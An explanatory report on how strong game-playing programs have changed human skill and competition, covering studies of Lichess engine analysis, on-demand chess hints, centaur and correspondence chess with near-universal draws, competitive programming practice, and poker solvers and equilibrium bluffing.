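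Bilalić and colleagues may also have missed some of the effect. They left out the first ten moves of every game because elite players know them from memory. In Go, the gains were largest in the opening, where players can prepare with a program in advance. If the neural engines mainly improved opening preparation in chess, much of the benefit would fall in the excluded moves.

In *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026) studied 3.9 million tournament games played between 2015 and 2023 by players rated 1,500 or higher. The share of draws rose from about 24% before the pandemic to about 28% after it. Stronger players draw more often, so the increase looks like a sign that play improved, yet the distribution of ratings hardly changed.

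Ben-Moshe and Genesove converted the rise in draws into rating points by comparing players after the pandemic with earlier players who had drawn equally often. Players rated 2,000 after the pandemic drew as often as players rated 2,144 before it, and those rated 1,700 drew as often as players formerly rated 1,906. On this measure the weaker group gained more, 206 points against 144. But the new draws replaced wins by both sides about equally, so a player's expected score against a familiar rival barely changed. The weaker players seem to have improved without taking more points from the stronger ones.

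The paper has no data on moves or on who used an engine. The neural engines arrived in September 2020, during the pandemic, so anything else that changed chess in those months could also have produced more draws. Bilalić and colleagues' result does not contradict the paper's, since twenty top players had less left to learn than ordinary tournament players.

### Learning to punish mistakes

Practice against a machine lacks the sudden blunders that people may make when they are tired or short of time. A chess computer may play badly, but it doesn't get tired. Someone who trains mainly against machines therefore gets less practice at noticing that an opponent has just made a mistake, which is the first step in exploiting it.

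Gaessler and Piezunka analyzed about 93,000 records of games between Western and Soviet players. They counted a move as a blunder if it was among the worst tenth by centipawn loss. An opponent's blunder raised the chance of winning by about 32 percentage points for players without access to chess computers and by about 30 points for players with access.

Players with access to the machines still won more often in both kinds of game, by 7.7 percentage points when the opponent did not blunder and 4.9 when the opponent did. The machines therefore made people better players overall, but the benefit was over a third smaller in games where the opponent blundered.

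The estimate barely reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it may have another explanation. A large enough blunder may decide the game regardless of the opponent, so training could matter less after a blunder even if trained players were just as good at spotting one. A direct test would be to check whether players with access missed the winning reply more often.

Machines can also replace the practice with other people that would teach this skill. Players with access to chess computers stronger than themselves entered fewer tournaments, presumably because they no longer needed tournaments for training. In Go, Shin Jin-seo said that replaying and discussing games with other professionals became "almost meaningless" once programs could give the exact winning probability of every move.

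Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* that professionals now maintain more complicated positions than they did before AlphaGo, but that their error rates still climb as unresolved fights accumulate.

Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated chess player, called AlphaZero his hero and began to sacrifice pieces for long-term advantages that are hard to calculate. Between July 2018 and October 2020 he played 125 elite games without a loss. Bilalić and colleagues found that his accuracy in 2018 and 2019 was among his best but no higher than in the early 2010s. His new style may have made opponents' decisions harder without bringing his own moves closer to a chess engine's. One player's record can't establish that, and his opponents may have played worse than usual during the streak.

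## Engine feedback in online chess

The chess-computer and Go studies compared people with and without access to a strong program. Today anyone with a web browser can use a free program far stronger than the world's best player, so most players no longer differ in access. They differ in whether they consult it, after which games, and how much of their own thinking they let it replace. When players make these choices for themselves, the stronger and more motivated ones seem to pull ahead, though it is hard to tell how much of their lead comes from the program.

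### Who asks for an analysis

Lichess is a free, non-profit chess website where people play more than 90 million games a month. After a game, a player can ask for an analysis by Stockfish, a free chess engine. The analysis shows how much each move helped or hurt and what the best move would have been. In 2024 Stockfish had a rating of 3,641. Magnus Carlsen, at his peak rating of 2,882, could expect to score about 12 points in 1,000 games against it.

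The most detailed evidence on who uses such feedback comes from a study of Lichess players that has gone through several versions since 2024. Lichess records that someone requested an analysis but not who, so the researchers used only games against bots, where the request almost certainly came from the human player. They took each player's rated bot games, up to the first 50, for a total of 403,010 games by 52,251 people. They ran Stockfish over all 70 million moves and gave each game an accuracy score out of 100, which averaged about 88.

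Players asked for an analysis of about 15% of their games. The estimated chance of a request was 21% after a win and 11% after a loss, although a lost game usually has more mistakes to learn from. This reluctance to look at losses was weaker among stronger players, shrinking by about 15% for every 300 rating points in the researchers' statistical model.

### Play after an analysis

To see whether feedback improved later play, the researchers estimated, in simplified form,

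accuracy = player's own level + time effects + β × analyses so far + chance

with adjustments for the opponent's strength, the player's current rating and the number of games played. As in the help-desk formula, the own-level term absorbs permanent differences such as talent, so β reflects changes over the same player's games.

Across all analyses, the association between analyzing a game and later accuracy (β) was zero. But each analyzed loss was associated with a 0.06-point increase in later accuracy, and each analyzed win with a 0.04-point decrease. The researchers think people who ask about a win mostly want praise. Another possibility is that players tend to ask after playing unusually well, and their next games are closer to their usual level.

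Both effects shrink as more of each player's games are counted. Over the first 30 games, the effect was 0.11 for losses and −0.09 for wins, and over the first 70 it was 0.03 and −0.01. If players learned a fixed amount from each analysis, the effects would not fade like this, though they might if players forgot what they learned.

The researchers also examined games against human opponents for a sample of about 2,500 of the players. Analyzing a loss to a bot was associated with 0.15 points higher accuracy in these games, but the effect of analyzing a win could have been due to chance. The researchers did not report whether the players won more often.

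The estimated gain per analysis was 0.037 points for players above the median rating of 1,575 and 0.021 for those below it, a difference too large to be chance. The strongest players gained most, but the weakest gained more than those in the middle.

These gains are small. At the estimated rates, analyzing 15% of 50 games, or seven or eight games, adds about 0.28 points of accuracy for a stronger player and 0.16 for a weaker one, widening the gap between them by 0.12 points. Accuracy varies from game to game with a standard deviation of 6.5 points, more than fifty times that increase. The wider gap would hardly affect who wins unless it kept growing over many more games.

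### Correcting for motivation

The bigger problem is self-selection. The formula accounts for constant differences in motivation between players, but a player's motivation also changes from month to month. Someone who decides to take chess more seriously may start analyzing losses, studying endgames and getting more sleep before games. If their accuracy then rises, the formula counts the whole gain as an effect of the analyses.

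The study dealt with this using a statistical method called a control function. The first step is to predict when a player will ask for an analysis, using some predictors that should affect requests without directly affecting play. For these, the study used whether the player knew about the feature and how much other players were using it that day.

The next step is to compare each prediction with what the player did. Suppose the model gives two players a 15% chance of asking for feedback. If the first asks and the second doesn't, the differences between outcome and prediction are 0.85 and −0.15. Something the model doesn't include made the first player ask, and motivation is a good candidate.

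In the last step, the researchers added this residual to the accuracy formula as another variable. If players who make many more requests than the model predicts also play better, its coefficient captures that difference, and β measures only the part of the gain associated with predicted requests. The researchers repeated the whole procedure 1,000 times on random draws of players to see how much the results depended on particular people.

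The apparent gains from feedback disappeared under the same method that had reversed the finding that players were reluctant to analyze their losses. For that finding, the method used separate predictors of losing, such as the opponent's strength, to account for bad days, when a player loses more and is also less inclined to analyze games. Once the model accounted for such days, players were more likely to request feedback after a loss than after a win.

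The reliability of the correction depends on the predictors in its first step. Awareness of the feature predicted requests almost perfectly, but players who explore a website's features may also be more motivated, so awareness may partly reflect the motivation that the correction is meant to remove. Use by other players is less likely to have this problem, but it had only a weak effect on requests. The corrected result is therefore good evidence that self-selection explains much of the apparent benefit, but weaker evidence that the benefit is exactly zero.

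### What remains of the widening gap

In the 2024 version, the researchers concluded that people learn from AI feedback on their losses, and that access to feedback widens the skill gap because stronger players ask for it at better moments and so learn faster. They suggested that using AI well is itself a skill. The latest version attributes the apparent learning gains to self-selection but still concludes that access widens the gap.

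These two claims are hard to reconcile. In the latest version, the researchers also write that motivated people improve regardless of AI. If so, the gap between keen and casual players would have widened even on a website without an engine, and the engine did not cause it.

An average effect of zero could still combine a gain for stronger players with a loss for weaker ones. Showing this would require applying the correction to each half separately, but the figures of 0.037 and 0.021 use only the ordinary adjustments and describe players who chose their own feedback. Both figures are positive even though the main formula gave an average of zero, which suggests that they reflect some differences between players as well as changes within individual players.

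The study does establish that stronger players are more willing to study their losses. This matters for any optional tool, since a weaker player who never opens the analysis can't gain from it. The Lichess data don't settle how much weaker players would gain if they did open it.

### Everybody learns the same openings

Feedback from a single engine may also make players more alike. Players who had asked for more analyses were more likely to repeat an opening from their last five games. Doubling the number of analyses raised the odds of a repeat by about 3%, and by more for stronger players. Because many players settled on the same openings, this may also have reduced the variety of openings across the site.

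To test whether the engine was responsible, the study compared the variety of openings in the 15 days before and after each of 42 updates to Lichess between 2020 and 2023. Variety fell after the 24 updates that involved the analysis feature. It rose slightly after the other 18, by an amount that could be chance.

Comparing AI-related updates with other updates controls for effects common to all website updates. But the researchers counted an update as AI-related if its release notes mentioned the word "analysis", a rough test that would treat a minor fix like a major improvement. They also excluded days with fewer than 100 games. Lichess hosts about three million games a day, so their measure probably covers only games against bots.

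Players' openings may have become less varied simply because players dropped bad ones, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't fully rule this out. But even a good opening can be a poor choice against an opponent who has studied it with the same engine. Carlsen varies his first moves so that opponents can't rely on memorized lines. The stronger Lichess players narrowed their choices most, as the best Go professionals did with their corner sequences, so opponents at that level have more reason to prepare for particular lines.

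### Help at the press of a button

Lichess players get engine advice after the game, when they have already done the thinking. In *Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning* (2025), Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani tested what happens when help is available during practice. Their participants were 216 chess club members, about half of them 18 or younger, who had trained for at least a year. They received $10 for taking part and could earn bonuses of up to $150 (Glessmer, *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, 2026).

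For twelve weeks, the participants played practice games against an engine that matched their level. The program alerted all of them when a position contained an important opportunity, without revealing the move. After they moved, it confirmed their choice or explained what they had missed. A randomly chosen group also had a button that revealed the best move at any time. According to *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, a description of the platform, the button was the only difference between the groups.

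INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* reports that participants with a button for on-demand AI help improved by 30%, while those without it improved by 64%. The button was assigned at random, so motivation can't explain the difference. Participants with the button played better during practice but worse when tested without help, and the gap was still there weeks after the training ended.

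Participants used the button about five times a game in the first week and 11 times a game in the last, when they were asking for a move every three or four turns, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning*. They recognized the drawback. "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on," one said. When the researchers asked what kind of training they would want in future, 40% of this group chose training with no tips, the most popular answer.

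The harm came from requests about positions that were difficult for the player but within reach. Requests about trivial or hopeless positions made little difference. Participants with the button also completed 24% fewer practice games, and many said that using it made success feel less like their own. Some of the lost learning may therefore have come from less practice. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, similarly found that gains on logic puzzles correlated with time spent thinking alone but not with the number of requests for help.

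Stronger players did not resist the button any better than beginners. More motivated players lost substantially less from having it, but they still learned less than those who had only the alerts. INSEAD Knowledge describes motivation as the hours a week a participant spent on chess before the study, while Knowledge at Wharton describes it as playing for enjoyment. Since people who practice more usually become stronger, the difference between more and less motivated players could turn into a skill gap over some years.

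Both groups improved more than club members who had no access to the platform. Those members hadn't joined the experiment, so some of the difference may again come from self-selection. But if the gain is real, a participant with the button would improve and still lose ground to a clubmate in the group without it, and relative skill decides who finishes higher in a club tournament.

### Practice before a contest without AI

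Yao studied the same problem over a longer period in competitive programming, following 10,419 users of Codeforces, an open practice website, from 2018 to 2025. The records don't show who used AI, so he looked for likely signs of it: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per problem, and fewer quick corrections after an error.

Among users who never appeared on the rosters of the two big supervised contests, those whose practice showed more of these traces improved more slowly. A difference of one standard deviation was associated with gaining about 18 fewer rating points after ChatGPT's release, or 6% of the average gain. Among users who reached a supervised contest, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. Among finalists who had started in the AI era, a shift towards AI-style practice was associated with somewhat higher team scores, though this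 result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

Yao thinks the qualifying rounds, which also ban AI, mainly let through people who use it to support their practice rather than replace it. This pattern fits the chess experiment. However, a programmer who solves most problems on the first attempt may be choosing easier problems or have less left to learn, with or without AI. The shift in practice style also doesn't coincide closely with the release of either GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, or ChatGPT. This evidence is therefore weaker than the experiment's, although it covers years instead of weeks and people for whom the contests matter a great deal.

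### Access and chosen use

Chess computers and Go programs seemed to narrow skill gaps, at least for a while, whereas the Lichess study suggests that feedback widens them. These results conflict less than they appear to because the studies measured different things. The natural experiments measured what happened to everyone in a group when a program became available, including people who never used it, while the Lichess study tracked players as they chose to use a program that everyone already had.

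A group's average gain from access to a program is roughly the share of its players who use it multiplied by the gain per user. Suppose 60% of strong players use a program and gain 20 rating points each, while 20% of weak players use it and gain 40 each. The strong group gains 12 points on average and the weak group 8, so access widens the gap by 4 points even though the program helps each weak user twice as much. If everybody used it, the gap would narrow by 20 points.

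The best players could learn nothing from early chess computers, however keen they were, and most Go professionals presumably used the strong programs, since studying is part of their job. In both cases, how much each user gained mattered more than who chose to use the tool. On Lichess, the engine can teach anyone, but most people play for fun, so who uses it and how they use it are likely to matter more there.

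The players also differed in skill. Even the weaker ones in the chess-computer study were good club players, and many would probably have belonged to the "stronger half" on Lichess, which starts at a rating of 1,575.

Two experiments in physics classes show the same contrast more directly, though the students were not competing. In *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters*, a 2025 study of 387 students, low achievers who had to use AI hints improved by about 0.67 standard deviations, while high achievers did not improve significantly. When students could choose when to ask for help, high achievers improved by 0.38 standard deviations. Each experiment lasted five weeks, and the first had only 121 participants, so the exact effect sizes are uncertain.

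Requiring weaker players to look at good advice may not be enough to narrow the skill gap. In *When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap*, Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul asked players at chess tournaments to evaluate positions from past games, then showed them the answers of a stronger or weaker adviser and let them revise. Advice from a stronger player did not bring the weaker participants closer to the better ones, though it could have. Participants tended to stick to their first evaluation, which hurt the weaker ones more because their first evaluations were worse.

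## Playing chess with an engine's help

Lichess players see the engine's advice after the game, and tournament players play without it. A few kinds of chess allow engine help before every move, which raises the question of how much a player's own skill still matters when they can always consult a much stronger engine.

### The freestyle tournament of 2005

The best-known account comes from former world champion Garry Kasparov (2010), who described in *The Chess Master and the Computer* his attempts to have people and machines play as partners after years of playing against each other. In an early match, he and his opponent could both use a computer, and they tied 3–3. "My advantage in calculating tactics had been nullified by the machine," Kasparov wrote.

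In 2005 the website Playchess.com held a "freestyle" tournament, which anyone could enter in a team with other people or computers. The prize money attracted groups of strong grandmasters with several computers each. As expected, teams of people and machines beat even the strongest machines, and Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. But two American amateurs running three computers at once won the tournament.

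Kasparov attributed the amateurs' win to their method. They were good at directing their computers to look deeply into particular positions, and he thought this outweighed both the grandmasters' understanding of chess and other teams' faster machines. One tournament isn't enough to distinguish a better method from good luck, but the result would be surprising if ordinary chess strength had decided the games.

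The date also matters, because by 2005 the best engines were beating strong human players in matches but still made mistakes that a patient user could catch. Arno Nickel, a German correspondence player whose rating in ordinary chess never rose above 2,128, won two games and drew one against Hydra that year, in a match that lasted many months.

### The same players with and without engines

Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage*, tested on a larger scale whether ordinary chess strength still matters. They collected data on every official tournament held by 2017 in two formats. In centaur chess, players may consult an engine at any time. In engine chess, the program chooses all the moves, but people select it, adjust its settings and oversee it. The researchers identified 112 participants with FIDE ratings and added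 their ordinary tournament games since 2000, for a total of 3,281 tournaments. The players' ratings averaged just over 1,800, and their engines' ratings averaged 3,155.

For each format, the researchers estimated how the chances of a win, draw or loss depended on both players' ordinary ratings, controlling for factors such as color and time limits. In ordinary chess, a player rated 183 points higher (one standard deviation) was about 22 percentage points more likely to win and 16 percentage points less likely to lose. If a draw counts as half a point, this adds about 19 game points per hundred games. In centaur chess, the same rating advantage had no detectable effect on winning and lowered the chance of losing by only about 2 percentage points, which adds roughly one game point per hundred games.

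Draws were more common when engines played a larger role. They made up 39% of ordinary games, 54% of centaur games and 77% of engine games, though the last figure comes from only about 120 games.

The strength of a player's engine didn't predict results either. Several of the best engines were free, and commercial ones cost about $60, so a player with a good engine usually faced an opponent who had one too.

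A player's record in earlier centaur games did predict results. A record one standard deviation better raised the chance of winning a centaur game by 7.6 percentage points. This record was unrelated to ordinary chess strength. If anything, people with better ordinary ratings had worse records in engine chess, although that estimate rests on 84 observations and narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

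Krakowski and colleagues think the new ability lies in choosing an engine, adjusting it to exploit the weaknesses of an opponent's engine, and building its database of openings. One sign that they may be right is that players who had used a larger number of engines lost fewer centaur games. The researchers found no published explanation of exactly how people add value in engine chess, perhaps because players don't want rivals to copy their settings.

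Past results are a rough measure of ability because they include any advantage that lasts from one tournament to the next, such as a faster computer. The researchers controlled for the engine's rating and the number of earlier games, but not for the power of each player's computer, so some of the apparent skill may come from better hardware. Self-selection is less of a problem, because the main results also held for 2005 to 2008, before the ratings of players in the different formats had drifted far apart.

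So engines nearly erased one skill gap and opened a smaller one that favored different people. Raising the chance of winning by 7.6 percentage points, without changing the chance of losing, adds about 4 points per hundred games, compared with 19 for the old advantage.

### What was left for people to add

The new gap has since shrunk too, and correspondence chess provides the clearest record of this. Players choose their moves at home over days or weeks, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows them to use engines. Its championship games give each player 50 days for every ten moves.

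Jon Edwards, an American who won the 32nd world championship in 2022, used to win by out-researching his opponents. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, gives an example from a published opening book. The book's move, which engines of the time also recommended, won a pawn but led to a drawn endgame. Edwards found another move that led to a winning endgame, which was too many moves ahead for the engines to calculate.

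Edwards says neural-network engines ended this. He thinks the main hope left for people is to maneuver slowly in positions where the pawns are locked and a plan may take dozens of moves. He tried this in the world final against Sergey Osipov, and also played exploitatively by choosing an opening partly because Osipov had once handled it inaccurately. Edwards wanted to make Osipov push one pawn forward three squares, and forcing the first square took 37 moves. He believed he could force the second, but that would have needed more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which makes the game a draw under the rules of chess. He tried another plan, and the game was still drawn.

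In *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (2023), Edwards denied that he won the title simply by having the best computers, though he added that his were very powerful. His two wins in the final are weak evidence either way. One came from an opponent's clerical error, and the other, according to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022), came against a player who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games.

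### World championships with almost no wins

A world championship final has 17 players, and each plays all the others once, for a total of 136 games. The champion of the 24th final, which began in 2009, won six of his 16 games, according to ICCF's *World Championship 24 Final*. The champion of the 28th won four, according to ChessBase's *A 30 month tournament*. Figures for later finals come from ICCF's *World Championship 29 Final*; *32nd ICCF WC statistics*, a count based on the federation's results; and Tani's (2025) *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*.

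| Final | Games drawn | Champion's wins | How the title was decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29th (2015–18) | 123 of 136 (90%) | 3 | Half a point ahead of the field |
| 32nd (2020–22) | 119 of 136 (88%) | 2 | Tie-break |
| 33rd (2022–25) | 126 of 136 (93%) | 1 each | Ten players shared it |

The 32nd final had even fewer real contests than the table suggests, because one player lost 13 of the 17 decisive games. Of the 120 games he didn't play in, 116 were draws, and The Spectator counted only one of the other four as an ordinary win.

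Nobody won a game in the 33rd ICCF World Championship final by playing better chess. In November 2023, when all 55 finished games were draws, a participant in the forum thread *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, started by Uski (2023), predicted that the only win might come from somebody miscopying an engine's move. Another replied that a player might also withdraw. Aleksandr Dronov, a three-time champion, died the following month.

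Dronov had drawn six of his games when he died, according to the obituary *Alexander Dronov, 1946-2023, three-times World Correspondence Chess Champion*. His other ten opponents were awarded wins. They had drawn all their other games, so they finished on 8½ points and shared the title. The six who had drawn with him finished on 8 and missed the title.

The 34th final is going the same way. By the federation's 2026 congress, 54% of the final's games had finished, and Tani (2026) noted in the *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* that all of them were draws.

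Nickel (2025), in *Not all draws are the same*, reports that around 98% of games in many tournaments are draws. The usual tie-breaks therefore don't help much, because they rely on the number of wins or the scores of the opponents a player beat. Nickel organized a trial of a new scoring system to separate tied players, in which a draw can be worth 3–1 to the player who ends with more material. Its inventor, Venceslav Rutar, concedes that the system increases the advantage of moving first. Another trial, mentioned in Uski's thread *ICCF tries to value draws*, makes players start from set openings. Championships between engines also do this, using risky, unbalanced positions because games from the normal start would mostly be draws.

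### Why equal help ends the contest

When both players use the same near-perfect engine, equal access closes the skill gap between them, and the quality of the advice prevents the mistakes that lead to wins.

In a simple model, a player loses only by making a serious mistake when the opponent doesn't. Suppose that without engines, the stronger player makes a serious mistake in 10% of games and the weaker in 40%. The stronger player then wins 0.4 × 0.9 = 36% of games and loses 0.1 × 0.6 = 6%. The remaining 58% are draws, so the stronger player's expected score is 65%.

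If both players now use an engine that prevents 95% of their mistakes, the stronger player errs in 0.5% of games and the weaker in 2%. The weaker player still errs four times as often, so the relative skill gap is unchanged. But 97.5% of games are now draws, close to Nickel's figure, and the stronger player's expected score is less than 51%. In this model, the difference between the two players' scores equals the difference between their error rates, so it approaches zero as both rates do.

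Two players who copied the moves of a much weaker engine, one that blundered in 30% of games, would have equal chances, but luck would still produce a winner in 42% of their games.

The model assumes that a game without serious mistakes is a draw. Nobody has proved this for chess, but players have long believed it. Wilhelm Steinitz, the first world champion, wrote that proper play on both sides ought to lead to a draw. According to The Spectator, 75% of the games in his 1886 title match had a winner, compared with fewer than 25% of the slow games in Magnus Carlsen's five title matches. Carlsen and his opponents played those games without live help. In Go, draws are very rare, so a game between two perfect advisers would still have a winner, but the result would depend on who had which color.

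### Open use and secret use

The earlier game between players rated 1,500 and 1,800, with stakes of 100 each and a fee of 10, shows what a sport's ban on live assistance affects. Suppose an engine plays at a 3,600 level, its user follows all its advice, and each player gets back 95 after a draw.

| Who uses an engine | Weaker player's expected score | Weaker player's profit per game | Stronger player's profit per game |
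|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 15% | −71 | +61 |
| Both, openly | 50% | −5 | −5 |
| Only the weaker player, secretly | almost 100% | +90 | −100 |

Allowing both players to use an engine moves 66 per game from the stronger player to the weaker one. This is about the best result a weaker competitor can hope for from a tool that the rival also has. Both players still pay a fee for a game with a predictable result, and the stronger player has no financial reason to play.

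So a ban on live assistance protects the advantage of stronger players. Weaker players accept it, presumably because most of them want to find out how well they play, usually against people of similar strength, and using an engine would prevent that. Spectators and sponsors also pay to see what people can do.

Secret engine use denies the opponent the choice they would have if engines were openly allowed, which is to use one too or decline to play. The opponent may also blame the loss on their own bad play. Even a little secret help matters. If it were worth 200 rating points, it would raise the 1,500 player's expected score from 15% to 36% and lower the honest opponent's by the same amount. Suspicion of cheating may also lead players to distrust the results of honest opponents who have improved.

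A ban therefore needs enforcement. Organizers can supervise players in a tournament hall, and Kasparov noted that online chess sites normally use detection programs. Poker sites ban live help for similar reasons. Correspondence players think about their moves at home, sometimes for more than two years, so nobody can watch them. In a comment under Nickel's article, one reader argued that the federation can't simply ban engines because only statistical programs could monitor their use. If a ban failed, players who obeyed it would lose to those who didn't. Permitting engines protects honest players from that, but the ICCF now has to find a way to choose a champion when almost every game is a draw.

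## Poker solvers

A chess engine can recommend a best move because both players see the whole board. Poker players hide their cards, and if someone bets only good hands, opponents soon learn to fold whenever that player bets. To earn money from good hands, a player also has to bluff, or bet with weak ones. A solver is a program that calculates, among other things, how often to bluff.

In Texas hold'em, the most popular form of poker, each player gets two private cards, and everyone shares up to five cards on the table. There are up to four rounds of betting. Facing a bet, a player can call (match it), raise it or fold (give up the hand). If there is no bet to match, a player can bet or check (stay in without betting). The pot goes to the best hand or to the last player who hasn't folded. Players measure their results in big blinds won per 100 hands (bb/100), where the big blind is the larger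 of two forced bets that start each hand.

### A bet of 100 into a pot of 100

*Most Important Fundamental Rule of Poker Strategy* (Ganzfried and Chiswick, 2019) analyzes a simplified last round of betting. Half the time, the bettor holds a hand that is sure to win, and otherwise one that is sure to lose. The caller always holds a hand in between. Suppose the pot contains 100, the bettor can bet 100 or check, and the caller can only call or fold.

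The caller risks 100 to win 200 (the 100 pot plus the 100 bet), so calling breaks even if one bet in three is a bluff. The caller should always fold if the bettor bluffs less often and always call if the bettor bluffs more often. In equilibrium, the bettor therefore bets every strong hand and half of the weak ones, which makes one bet in three a bluff. A bluffing bettor risks 100 to win 100, so the caller makes bluffing break even by calling half the time.

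Over four typical hands, two strong and two weak, this balanced bettor bets both strong hands, bluffs with one weak hand and gives up the other. If the caller always folds, the bettor wins the pot of 100 three times. If the caller always calls, the bettor wins 200 with each strong hand and loses 100 on the bluff. Either way the bettor earns 300, or 100 per bet.

Bluffing is pointless against someone who always calls. A bettor who drops the bluff earns 400 from the two strong hands, or about 133 for each of the three hands the balanced player would have bet. The table shows the bettor's earnings over the four hands.

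| Bettor's strategy | Caller always calls | Caller calls half the time | Caller always folds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Bets only strong hands | 400 | 300 | 200 |
| Bets every hand | 200 | 300 | 400 |

A beginner who copies the balanced strategy earns 300 here, whether the opponent is an expert or a terrible player. Only someone who knows what the caller tends to do can earn the extra 100.

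### How a solver finds the right mixture

Solvers arrive at "one bluff in three" by playing against themselves, usually with a method called counterfactual regret minimization. After each round, the program calculates each available action's regret, which is how much more that action would have earned than the strategy it used. The program adds up the regrets over all rounds and then chooses the actions with the highest totals more often.

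Suppose both sides of the example start by choosing at random, so that half of all bets are bluffs. A call then earns 50 on average and a fold earns nothing, so the caller's regret favors calling, and the caller always calls in the next round. Every bluff now loses 100, so the bettor stops bluffing. The caller then faces only strong hands and starts to fold, until bluffing is profitable again. Each side keeps overshooting, but its average strategy over all rounds approaches the equilibrium.

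In *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) applied a faster version of this method to two-player hold'em with fixed bet sizes, a game with about 319 trillion decision points. They used 200 computers with 24 processor cores each. Even a perfect opponent would win less than a thousandth of a big blind per hand from the resulting strategy. Someone who played perfectly against it 12 hours a day for 70 years would still not have won enough to be sure it had a flaw.

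Hold'em is a far larger game when bet sizes aren't fixed, so programs solve a simplified version. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* describes Brown and Sandholm's program Pluribus, which treated similar hands as identical and considered at most 14 bet sizes at any point. It calculated its basic strategy in eight days, using about $144 of rented computing time, and then searched for improvements during play.

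Commercial solvers such as PioSOLVER usually start partway through a hand. The user enters the cards that each player might plausibly hold by then, and the program solves the rest. If the user misjudges those cards, the program gives an excellent answer to the wrong question. Ganzfried and Chiswick wrote in 2019 that studying this way took a lot of time and considerable technical savvy. It has since become much easier. Pitt (2026), in *More Powerful Than Ever*, relays a claim by the company GTO Wizard that a tournament calculation which used to take about 30 minutes now takes seconds, even on a phone. (GTO stands for "game theory optimal", the players' name for equilibrium play.)

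### Where the guarantee stops

An equilibrium strategy can't lose on average in a two-player game without a fee, provided the players take turns in each seat. Taking turns matters because the dealer, who acts last in most betting rounds, has an advantage, as Bowling and colleagues proved for the game they studied. An equilibrium player should expect to lose in the other seat and make up for it as dealer.

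The guarantee does not hold with three or more players. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with a game in which several players each choose a spot on a ring and try to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, and there are infinitely many of them. If each player chooses a spot from a different equilibrium, they may end up bunched together.

Most online tables have about six players, and with that many, a solver's strategy can be very good but isn't guaranteed to avoid losing. Brown and Sandholm found that Pluribus beat elite professionals at six-player tables. Paterson and Sanders (2025) object in *Playing the Player* that Pluribus actually lost chips and came out ahead only after a statistical correction for luck. Some correction is reasonable, since luck can hide a real advantage for tens of thousands of hands, but the claim that Pluribus won depends on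 the correction method.

A fee changes even the two-player game. If the site takes 5% of the pot with no upper limit, it takes 15 from a called pot of 300 in the example. A caller who wins now makes 185 instead of 200, so calling a balanced bettor, which used to break even, loses 5 on average. The bettor's average profit per bet falls from 100 to 90 if the opponent calls and to 95 if the opponent folds. Most sites cap the fee, so it matters less in large pots. *A Survey on Game Theory Optimal Poker* (Sonawane and Chheda, 2024) points out that if everyone at a table played the equilibrium strategy, nobody would make a profit. With a fee, they would all lose money on average.

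### Profiting from other people's mistakes

Equilibrium play profits from some mistakes. In the example, a bettor who checks a strong hand wins only the pot of 100, whereas betting it would have earned 150 on average against a caller who calls half the time. But a balanced bettor earns nothing extra from a caller who never folds, and profiting from that mistake requires exploitative play.

In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained a program to remember earlier hands against the same opponent and adjust its play. In a toy version of poker with six cards, it won about one big blind per hand from flawed opponents, twice as much as a similar program that played close to equilibrium. Those opponents were simple programs with fixed habits, though, and people who keep losing in the same way may change how they play.

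If they do, exploitation becomes expensive. In the example, a bettor who has stopped bluffing earns 400 until the caller notices and starts folding, and then 200. In Scientific American's *Professional Poker Players Know the Optimal Strategy but Don't Always Use It*, the former professional Igor Kurganov says that every adjustment to an opponent's mistake makes a player exploitable in turn, so he considers adjusting worthwhile mainly against people who understand the game less well.

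According to Pitt's *GTO Wizard Launches Major Updates to its PLO Solver* (2026), GTO Wizard users can now enter an opponent's mistakes and have the program calculate the most profitable reply. But someone still has to notice the mistake, estimate how common it is and judge how long it will last. A solver therefore substitutes for skill when a player wants to stop losing, but complements it when the player wants to win more from weak opponents.

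### Did solvers shrink the professionals' advantage?

The Hendon Mob's *Is Online Poker Dead with the Evolution of GTO Solvers?* describes a common worry that near-perfect play has made online poker unprofitable for people. This seems plausible because professionals would find fewer mistakes to profit from if everybody copied the same strong strategy. Testing it would require comparing win rates for similar players before and after solvers spread, around 2015. Good data on the later period seem to be missing, so nobody can say with confidence how much the skill gap has changed.

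Potter van Loon and colleagues used records from October 2009 to September 2010. They took everyone who had played at least 1,000 hands in the first six months, ranked them by their winnings, and followed them for another six months. In the second period, the former top tenth won 5.1 bb/100 before the fee and the former bottom tenth lost 5.9 bb/100, with more weight given to people who played more. This gap of 11 bb/100 is a good baseline for judging whether solvers later narrowed the difference in payoffs.

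Some more recent figures aren't comparable with the older ones. UC Davis' *Success Is Not Just How You Play Your Cards* reports a study in which 10% to 15% of players were profitable, whereas Potter van Loon and colleagues found 32% after the fee. The lower share does not necessarily mean that winning became harder, because more than half of the accounts in the older data played fewer than 100 hands, and over so few hands luck alone leaves many people ahead. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) puts the win rate of strong professionals at around 5 bb/100, close to the old figure for the top tenth, but this is a rule of thumb from a company that sells a solver.

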